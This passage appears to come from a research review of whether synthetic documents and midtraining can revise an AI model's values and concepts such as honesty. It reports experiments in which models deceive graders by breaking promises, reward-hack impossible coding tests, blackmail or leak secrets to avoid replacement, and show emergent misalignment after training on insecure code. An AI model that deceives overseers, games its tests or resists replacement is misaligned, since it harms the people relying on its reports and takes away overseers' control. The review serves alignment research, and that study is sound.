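This is strong evidence that the model's tendency to act honestly changed, but there is no sign that its concept of honesty did. The documents changed who wanted honesty but not what it meant. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead. This model clearly recognised its misconduct at the time, whereas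 it was unclear whether Li and colleagues' models did. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The honesty experiment has a weaker control than the coding experiment. It set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership and didn't test a pair of other authorities for comparison, so the late checkpoint's larger response could partly come from recalling these particular documents better. The results also don't describe the released o3, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

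They do suggest how a revision could pass its tests and still fail. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach the wider notion of dishonesty, and the model learns that graders penalize statements that are true but misleading. Even if the model has exactly the concept of dishonesty the developer wanted, it could tell the buyer about the crash in every test that looks graded, then write "two years without a scratch" for a real seller.

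### Rewarding honesty in many settings

OpenAI had published more encouraging results a month earlier, in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated difficult conversations in 12 domains, each with its own marking criteria. In one conversation, a user writing about Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and asks whether it exists. To answer well, the assistant must withdraw the claim and explain what the real evidence supports.

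These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was standard. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and helpful conduct, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 tests and worse by a statistically significant margin on 3.

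The training's effects also carried over between domains. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one test, its score for not cheating at impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The reward mattered more than the subject matter. Training on the full set of conversations but rewarding general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on the ten tests Jagadeesh and colleagues checked.

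To test whether the good behaviour would persist under pressure, researchers added a prompt telling both models to play a bad medical adviser. The average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the standard model, and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model trained on the traits. A prompt to be a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore its prompt.

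Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a set of general alignment questions, the score fell by 0.46 for a model with no reinforcement learning and by 0.07 for the model trained on the traits. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the falls were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.31. This comparison doesn't show that the traits made the difference, because the other model had no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of any such training might make behaviour harder to change.

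These results show a broader and firmer tendency to behave well, but they give little evidence about the model's concept of honesty. Scores improved on MASK, among other tests, but MASK counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a model could improve on it while keeping the old definition of dishonesty. The Crohn's conversation doesn't require a new definition either, since most people would already call it dishonest to stand by a citation they can't verify.

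The reward-seeking experiment also raises doubts about why the model improved. It may have learned to care about being truthful in new situations, or it may have learned that graders generally reward truthfulness and then treated each new test as graded. Either would raise scores across many domains. Højmark and colleagues' documents could help distinguish these explanations. A developer could train one copy of the model to believe that graders reward completing the task at any cost, train another to believe that they reward honesty, and see whether both copies keep their promises.

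## Does a revision survive later training?

The animal-welfare documents in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment lost their advantage after 5,000 ordinary training examples. Commercial models go through much more training than that. After pretraining, a developer usually trains a model on a very large number of sample conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. A wider notion of dishonesty taught before these stages has to survive them, even though hardly any of the later training concerns true but misleading statements.

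Unrelated training may gradually erase a revision, and contradictory training may replace it. But documents a model is trained on early can change what it learns from later examples, and several of the encouraging results depend on this effect. The experiments mostly concern how an AI system should behave or which rule it should follow in making a choice, and none of them redefines a moral word.

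### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that were trained on different text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI system could misbehave but chose not to. Another model was trained on a similar amount of text about AI systems that did misbehave.

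The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. Before any assistant training, a model with ordinary training data chose the bad option 45% of the time, while a model whose training data included documents about good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. Most of the scenarios in those documents came from the test questions, but the effect was just as large on separate questions that had no matching documents.

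Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same assistant training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good behaviour. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the training that came before this stage worked nearly as well as using them throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model.

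The assistant training was a fairly easy test of whether a revision survives. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic content, and had little to do with the choices in the questions, and it included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. After assistant training, the model previously trained on text about misbehaving AI systems chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did, which suggests that models don't simply copy the behavior described in their training text.

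### The same examples with different lessons

Early documents can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues wrote two model specs that called for the same preferences in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other as a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

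In the car example, documents explaining why a misleading truth is dishonest might lead the model to learn the rule "don't mislead with true statements" from the sample answers, rather than "mention any crash".

Li and colleagues then tried the method on serious misconduct. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. After reading documents about it, the models trained on short conversations that followed it, none of which involved working as an agent. These are the rates of misconduct:

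| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents or sample conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Sample conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then sample conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is Li and colleagues' deliberative alignment baseline, which includes only the method's fine-tuning stage and omits its reinforcement learning. Documents without the sample conversations did much worse than both together.

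The documents helped most when sample conversations were scarce. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to do as well as it did without them. But as the number of conversations rose towards 80,000, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, if the conversations included written reasoning. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the documents may add little after heavy training in reasoning, though the test had become too easy to settle the question.

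### Bare rules and explained rules

The content of the spec also affected how well the models generalised. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the first.

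When trained on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify causing harm 20% of the time. The rate was 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

The same thing could plausibly happen with honesty. A model that knows only the rule "never leave a buyer with a false belief" could reason that mentioning the crash would make the buyer wrongly think the car was unsafe, and so leave it out. An explanation of why buyers need the truth would make that reading of the rule harder to defend.

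### Reinforcement learning in the same direction

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of training on documents about Anthropic's constitution last through reinforcement learning. They had already found that training on a large set of such documents, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, lowered a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. For this test they prepared four versions of a small Claude model. They trained one only on ordinary conversations and tasks. They trained the other three on the documents first, then trained one on the same ordinary material, one on examples of harmless conduct, and one on answers about the model's own values.

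All four versions then went through reinforcement learning designed to make them less harmful. Kutasov and colleagues found that the versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably.

This is good evidence that the documents add something that reinforcement learning alone doesn't. It is weaker evidence that their effect would survive training with other aims, because the rewards and the documents encouraged much the same conduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed grading if its training rewarded that.

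Anthropic has used these methods in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail test after its full training. This is some evidence that such revisions survive later training in practice, but Anthropic also changed other parts of the training.

### Effects that fade with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests a different kind of later training. OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (about 340 million tokens). It trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving systems and gave a third copy neither set. It then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering to teach all three to reason, with no safety training.

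The copies still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The gaps were even smaller on the questions that had no matching documents.

On most tests of realistic conversation, the copy that had read about good behaviour scored about the same as the copy that had read about bad behaviour. Both scored at least as well as the third copy, which suggests that reading about the subject mattered more than whether the behaviour in the stories was good or bad. The stories about good behaviour did help on blackmail, but the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

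According to OpenAI's summary, the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. However, they persisted on the questions closest to the documents, so at least part of the problem was that they never transferred to distant tasks. A developer might fix poor transfer with more varied documents, but would need to change the later training if it were erasing what the model had learned.

### A shipping clerk with two motives

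In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which the method fails. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, with one of two possible motives: to pay as little as possible, or to obey a charter that ignores cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties.

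Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group on unrelated text. All were then trained on ordinary conversations, to teach them to follow instructions, and on 8,192 sample assignments. In the basic version, a clerk with either motive would pick the same crew every time.

For example, one voyage has a difficulty of 4 and needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and would cost 405 coins in total. No other crew has a skill above 3, and the cheapest of them, Uvara, would cost 510. Kest is therefore both the only qualified crew and the cheapest. If Uvara had charged 35 coins for mobilisation instead of 235, its total would have been 310, and the case would have been diagnostic because the cheapest crew would have been unqualified.

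Baines and colleagues tested the models on diagnostic cases. The table shows how often versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, chose the charter's crew. The columns describe the 8,192 sample assignments.

| Documents | Motives always agree | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
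| Unrelated text, 190 million tokens | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the samples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed, as in the cheese experiment. But when 164 of the 8,192 samples showed the clerk choosing the cheapest crew instead of following the charter, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the model not trained on documents about the charter. Little of the documents' effect remained, and even a billion tokens of midtraining barely helped.

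These 164 samples had more influence than their 2% share of the total suggests, because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well and so didn't push the model towards either. A charter-following model gets only the 164 wrong, and training lowers the loss on them by moving the model towards profit.

The same reasoning explains why a few good examples help so much. The control model saw no documents about the charter, but 164 samples in the charter's favour were enough for it to follow the charter 77% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, followed it 85% of the time with those samples alone, compared with 75% after 190 million tokens of midtraining with ambiguous samples.

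The preference for profit was somewhat harder to reverse. Baines and colleagues write that the conflicting samples reversed the preference in both directions, but after 164 samples favouring the charter, the profit-trained GLM model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's. The control model also leaned towards profit when the samples were ambiguous, so the charter samples may have had to overcome an existing preference for profit as well as the one added by training.

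The conflicting samples also made the charter-trained model sensitive to price. After ambiguous samples, it still chose the charter's crew at about the same rate, whatever the crew's price. After the 164 profit samples, it chose that crew less often as the price rose.

A developer would not have discovered any of this by asking the models about their values. Baines and colleagues compared the charter-trained model that followed the charter 90% of the time with the one that followed it 13% of the time. The two knew the charter's rules about equally well. They were also about equally likely to recite the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and to say that rules should come before profit.

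### Rules that nobody demonstrates

A developer can't demonstrate a broad concept of dishonesty in every situation, so the model has to learn some cases from the documents alone. Baines and colleagues tested this with seven of the charter's rules. The documents covered all seven. The sample assignments all followed the charter this time, but they depended on only five of the rules. One of the two rules left out of the samples was the limit of three voyages a week.

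Every model, including the control model, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the other two rules, the documents raised GLM's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% and Gemma 27B's from 26% to 37%, but both models remained far from reliable.

Much of the gain depended on worked examples. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents that worked through the two missing rules with documents that only described them. In a related test on a 12-billion-parameter model with ambiguous samples, removing worked examples of every rule lowered charter-following from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. So training on an advice column that works through the case of a misleading car advertisement will probably be more effective than training on an essay about candour.

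Fine-tuning on some rules can weaken others. Baines and colleagues also taught models about "Python 4", an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its rules and did not need four others. After 1,024 programs, GLM's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%. Its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%, although no program had contradicted them. If concepts behave like these rules, a developer who fine-tunes a model only on examples of honesty in car sales could weaken what it learned from the documents about honesty in job references.

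Replacing the sample assignments with reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence. When a version of Gemma 4 learned the ambiguous task this way without written reasoning, it chose mostly by price whether or not it had read about the charter, with a gap of only 8% between the two cases. When it could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and used it to narrow the choice, but then picked the cheapest crew. The rewards favoured neither motive, so the model may have settled on the one that was easier to apply.

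### Repeating the earlier experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated both of Li and colleagues' experiments, rebuilding the parts that the original team hadn't released. For the cheese experiment they used six models and asked whether the documents mattered more when the cheese conversations followed. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the intended value, $M$ marks training on the documents and $F$ marks training on the cheese conversations, the quantity is

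$$T(M,F) - T(\text{no }M,F) - T(M,\text{no }F) + T(\text{no }M,\text{no }F)$$

The first two terms give the effect of the documents with the cheese conversations, and the last two subtract the documents' effect without those conversations. A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations, beyond any change the documents caused by themselves. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. On Llama, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability. The method seems to work sometimes, for reasons nobody has identified, and each result comes from a single training run.

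The misconduct experiment held up better. Baines and colleagues reproduced the low misconduct rate on Qwen2.5, at 6%, then replaced some of the good sample conversations with ones that violated the spec. With 2% bad samples, misconduct rose to 31% in the model trained on the documents and 65% in the one that wasn't. With 20% bad samples, the document-trained model reached 67%, as high as before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the samples were bad.

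The documents did protect against a small amount of bad data, though less than the original paper suggested. The paper's figures on this point are hard to interpret because misconduct was about 50% in its test of bad samples even when none were present, but only 5% in its main result for the same training.

### A new word with a meaning from documents

The closest experiment to revising a definition taught a model a new word instead of changing the meaning of an existing one. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. The word named a "quarantine" mode in which AI systems may misbehave for research, although they behave well everywhere else.

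The researchers then trained the model, which has 120 billion weights, on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never used the word. Finally, they fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, using a prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. They hoped it would associate the bad advice with that mode and not become worse in general.

It partly did. Without the word in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On other tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. The word's meaning had therefore lasted through the ordinary conversations and affected what the model learned afterwards. Documents that linked the word to harmless habits, such as steering every answer towards baking, also helped somewhat, so not all of the benefit came from that meaning.

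The dangerous fine-tuning tied risky advice to familiar words as well as to the new one. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode", which doesn't contain the new word, the rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51%. The same prompt had produced no risky advice before that fine-tuning.

More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, risky advice was least common after 300 million tokens, at 26%, and rose to 38% after 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the many descriptions of misconduct better than the condition attached to them, as in *Negation Neglect*. The method also failed on a smaller model of the same family and gave mixed results on a larger one. Prompting the model during fine-tuning with a simple statement that it gives harmful advice reduced risky advice more and worked about as well on the other tests.

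### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what the later training taught and in how far the test was from the training material:

| Experiment | Later training | Test | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Mostly on other subjects | Close to the documents | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrated the spec | Far from the documents | Yes |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewarded similar conduct | Far from the documents | Yes |
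| OpenAI | Reasoning, with no safety training | Close and far | Only close |
| Baines and colleagues, ambiguous samples | Fitted both motives | Same task | Yes |
| Baines and colleagues, 164 profit samples | Opposed the charter | Same task | Very little |

Whether later training opposes a revision seems to matter more than how much later training there is. In Tice and colleagues' study, the effect lasted through more than two million largely unrelated conversations, while 164 opposing samples nearly removed the charter's effect. Opposing samples also weaken a revision less when the rest of the data supports it. The other 98% of conversations demonstrated the spec in the repeat of the misconduct experiment, but supported neither side in the dispatch experiment.

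OpenAI's result doesn't really conflict with Tice and colleagues'. Both found an effect on questions close to the documents, and Tice and colleagues didn't test anything as distant as agentic work. OpenAI's result seems harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' success on a distant test. But OpenAI's models never trained on sample conversations that showed the documents' values in practice, and Li and colleagues found that documents were much less effective without such conversations. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories and articles about what other AI systems chose, while Li and colleagues' explained the principles the model itself should follow.

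The order of training can't be the whole reason that ordinary instruction training wore away the concern for animals in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's models but left Tice and colleagues' effect in place. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that order was responsible, because they taught the documents to a model that was already an assistant. But when they started from the base version of Llama in another experiment, ordinary conversations still greatly lowered the model's concern for animals, while reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. They also used only a few thousand documents, while Tice and colleagues used hundreds of millions of tokens.

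No experiment has varied all these conditions together. A useful experiment would teach a model a spec through documents and sample conversations, then train it at length with reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

The most immediate risk to the wider notion of dishonesty is ordinary training data that a developer might add without much thought. Suppose the developer later fine-tunes the model on 8,192 successful car advertisements. Most would fit either definition, but if a couple of hundred say something like "two years without a scratch" about a car with a hidden crash, those would fit only the old one. Finding and rewriting those advertisements would probably protect the revision better than training on another hundred million tokens of documents about honesty.

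## Why do old associations override new definitions?

A model can learn a new definition, defend it in an argument and still behave according to the old one. In one experiment, researchers taught a model that reward hacking, which means getting a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is compatible with good behaviour. The model came to agree, but when it then learned to hack, it also became more willing to deceive and blackmail people. This change was larger than in a model that had never learned to approve of hacking.

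### One bad habit

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazi ideology and say that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. It did this in 20% of its answers to a chosen set of questions, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

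Nothing in the training data praised Nazis, so the link between insecure code and bad conduct must have come from what the model had learned earlier. One explanation is that the model already associated secretly flawed code with malice, so training it to write such code made it more malicious in general. A control experiment supports this. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class, training on the same code did not have this effect on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, so the association doesn't depend on assistant training.

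### Explaining the habit away

If the association causes the harm, a developer can try giving the model an innocent reason for the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when the model is in use. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Training on insecure code caused far less emergent misalignment when the prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

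They suggest that the sentence makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves the model less to learn. The loss function for fine-tuning shows why this could work. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, training pushes its score up in proportion to

$$1-p$$

If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, training's push toward that word falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

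A recently learned association can also limit how far a trained behavior spreads. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these training prompts limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, although "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. In both cases, the training prompt still had to evoke the association.

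### Documents in favour of hacking

An inoculation prompt helps only developers who control the prompts during the training that causes the problem. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether synthetic document finetuning (SDF) could protect a model in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents, totaling about 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their training tasks. One document, a magazine article dated 2035, describes an AI agent that drove a racing boat in circles to collect bonus points, and argues that finding such loopholes became a foundation of trustworthy AI.

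They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones, and the revision seemed to work. In every test, the trained model expressed the new view more often than the original did, even when another model argued against that view. It also judged the hacked solutions from the later training more favourably. This experiment is closer to revising a moral concept than most of the experiments on false facts, because it concerns whether a kind of conduct counts as good.

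Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt described how to cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for problems such as deception and willingness to help with misuse. The other two measured whether the model would use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

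The runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them, where higher is worse. Their average with the documents was worse on all ten measures. Putting a similar message in the training prompt worked much better. Models trained with prompts that approved of hacking still learned to hack, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

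Some of the gap was there before any hacking. The documents alone raised the blackmail measure from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny can't fully explain, and this adds about 0.09 to an average of ten measures. These are the average scores without it:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
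| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack raised the score about four times as much in the model that approved of hacking. That model also learned to hack sooner, but this probably didn't give it more practice, because this kind of reinforcement learning stops changing a model once all its attempts succeed. When Jose and Stastny trained the same model on a version of the problems that didn't allow cheating, its score rose only to 0.334.

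Jose and Stastny also tested whether documents could affect the results of this training at all. A second set of about 19,000 documents claimed that AI systems that hack their rewards also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Llama didn't already associate the two strongly. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone made it much more likely to give consequentialist reasons for moral choices, but the combination did. This resembles the cheese experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in which documents determined which values a model learned from identical conversations. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, SDF can add an association that shapes later training but can't override an existing one of similar depth.

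### How far the result goes

Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the experiment used one model, one set of coding problems and far less training than a large developer might use to teach its own model spec. They add that reward hacking may be unusually closely linked to misconduct in the text that models learn from. The benefit of inoculation prompts is also uncertain, since an earlier replication they cite, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, found no measurable benefit on other models.

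Another difference is that the consequentialism documents were meant to make hacking lead to a new trait, while the others were meant to stop hacking from leading to misconduct. Preventing a side effect might be harder than causing one, whatever the model learned in pretraining. A fairer comparison would be to first teach a model an invented link between hacking and some harmless trait, then try to break that link with a second set of documents.

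The behaviour presented as good in the documents also differs from what the model did. In the magazine article, a good AI system finds loopholes and tells its developers about them, and the danger is that a system will exploit them silently. A model that ends a program before the tests run has exploited a loophole without reporting it, so if it had fully absorbed the article, it would have some reason to think it was misbehaving. The inoculation prompts, by contrast, described the exact hacks, and one explicitly requested hacking. They may have worked better partly because the approval in them covered what the model actually did. The model viewed the hacked solutions favourably, which is evidence against this explanation, but it may have been responding to the general idea of reward hacking rather than the details. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks might have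 worked better.

### Does pretraining outweigh the revision?

The simplest explanation for the failure is the amount of training data. Jose and Stastny used hundreds of millions of tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. If each token counted equally, no revision of a practical size could succeed.

Training tokens don't all count equally. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI systems worked nearly as well when added late in training as when spread throughout it. In the ship-dispatch experiments, 164 sample assignments largely undid the effect of up to a billion tokens of documents. The strength of the particular association is a better candidate explanation for the override than the total amount of text. It would account for why the consequentialism documents worked and the hacking documents didn't, and why implausible facts are harder to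 implant than plausible ones.

A strong prior association can't explain every failure. The ship-dispatch charter was fictional, so the model couldn't have learned a rival version of it in pretraining. Baines and colleagues concede that a general preference for profit probably came from pretraining, which may have made the 164 samples favouring profit more effective. Yet 164 samples favouring the charter cut the profit-trained model's rate of profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. A small amount of conflicting data can therefore weaken a revision even when the revision agrees with the model's earlier preferences.

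*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post, suggests another reason why a revision might have little effect. Language models are good at recognising where a text came from, so they may identify synthetic documents as fabricated and learn from them differently. This could matter in some cases, but it doesn't explain the contrast in *Shallow Beliefs*, because the synthetic documents about consequentialism came from the same process.

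### A new link beside the old one

The volume of documents also doesn't explain why they made the model's behavior worse. If the documents had only been too weak, the model should have behaved about as badly as one never trained on them.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct, and that this outweighed the approval of hacking that the documents taught. The magazine article shows how that could happen, because it has to state the old view in order to reject it, for example by describing hacking as "not a symptom of misalignment". Mayne and colleagues' model similarly learned to deny that an invented man was a dentist but still tended to put "dentist" after his name. Nobody has measured the link between hacking and misconduct inside the Llama model, so this explanation remains a guess.

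Whether or not the old link grew stronger, a revision can succeed in ordinary tests without removing it. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent influences on a choice can then be added together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, similarly treat the values a model expresses as the joint result of its weights, its prompt and its reasoning. Let $a$ be the prior association's push towards the old reading of a word, $r$ the effect of the revision, and $c$ the effect of a cue in the context. The probability of the old reading is

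$$P(\text{old}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+r+c)}}$$

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The cue could be a user's remark that every word the car seller said was true.

| Situation | Prior | Revision | Cue | Total | Old reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, before the revision | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 99.8% |
| Familiar word, revised | +6 | −8 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| Familiar word, revised, with the cue | +6 | −8 | +4 | +2 | 88% |
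| No prior, revised | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| No prior, revised, with the cue | 0 | −8 | +4 | −4 | 2% |

The old association is as strong as ever after fine-tuning, and the revision outweighs it by only 2. That is enough to give the familiar word its new reading 88% of the time without the cue, so a developer who tests only that case may think that the old association has mostly gone. The cue adds 4 to the old reading, which is enough to bring it back. If the model had started with no preference, the same revision and cue would leave the old reading at 2%. To get the same 2% with the familiar word, the revision would need a strength of −14.

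Real models may not combine influences by simple addition, and a cue might also weaken the revision itself. But the calculation shows that a revision can fail badly without being erased. It also suggests making the revision stronger than ordinary tests require or weakening the prior association directly. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that more text in favour of the new view may not weaken that association.

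### Revisions that depend on cues

The revision's strength may also vary with the setting. Suppose it contributes −8 in conversations like the training data but only −3 elsewhere. In those other settings, the total for the familiar word is then +3, and the model uses the old reading 95% of the time, even when no cue favours it.

Emergent misalignment provides the best evidence of this kind of dependence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on 200 benign samples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show that misalignment can seem to be gone and still appear in some contexts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user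 mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The same pattern appeared with code. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When instructed to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The good examples had changed its behaviour in most settings, but not in those that resembled the bad examples.

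Further training can greatly reduce this problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained only on insecure code on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. This was about ten times its rate on ordinary questions, but far below the 65% that earlier researchers had found in coding contexts without this further training.

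Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behaviour they are meant to suppress. One dataset contained 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in an unusual format. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten attempts, this suppressed the behaviour when no system prompt was present. When they put the training prompt back, those models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behaviour, so similarity to the training prompt in wording could matter more than similarity in meaning.

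Training on written reasoning as well as answers seems to help. DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that presented this as a game. When it was trained on the answers alone, 6.3% of its answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when it was also trained on the reasoning.

Dubiński and colleagues also propose that inoculation works less well when the prior association is stronger. They point out that the training prompt brought back the Hitler persona almost every time, while the rate of misaligned answers reached 31% for insecure code. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers, the rate was 11.6% if it had written the answers itself and 21.6% if another model had. The ordering fits their proposal, but the experiments used different data, prompts and measures, and nobody measured how strong each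 association was beforehand.

Training on documents may make a revision more dependent on context than training on conversations does. According to Jose and Stastny, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger tried in a 2026 study to limit the misalignment that results from training a model only to be helpful. Their remedy combined documents with sample conversations based on a constitution. Adding the documents brought no improvement, and models trained with them showed more conditional misalignment than models trained on the conversations alone.

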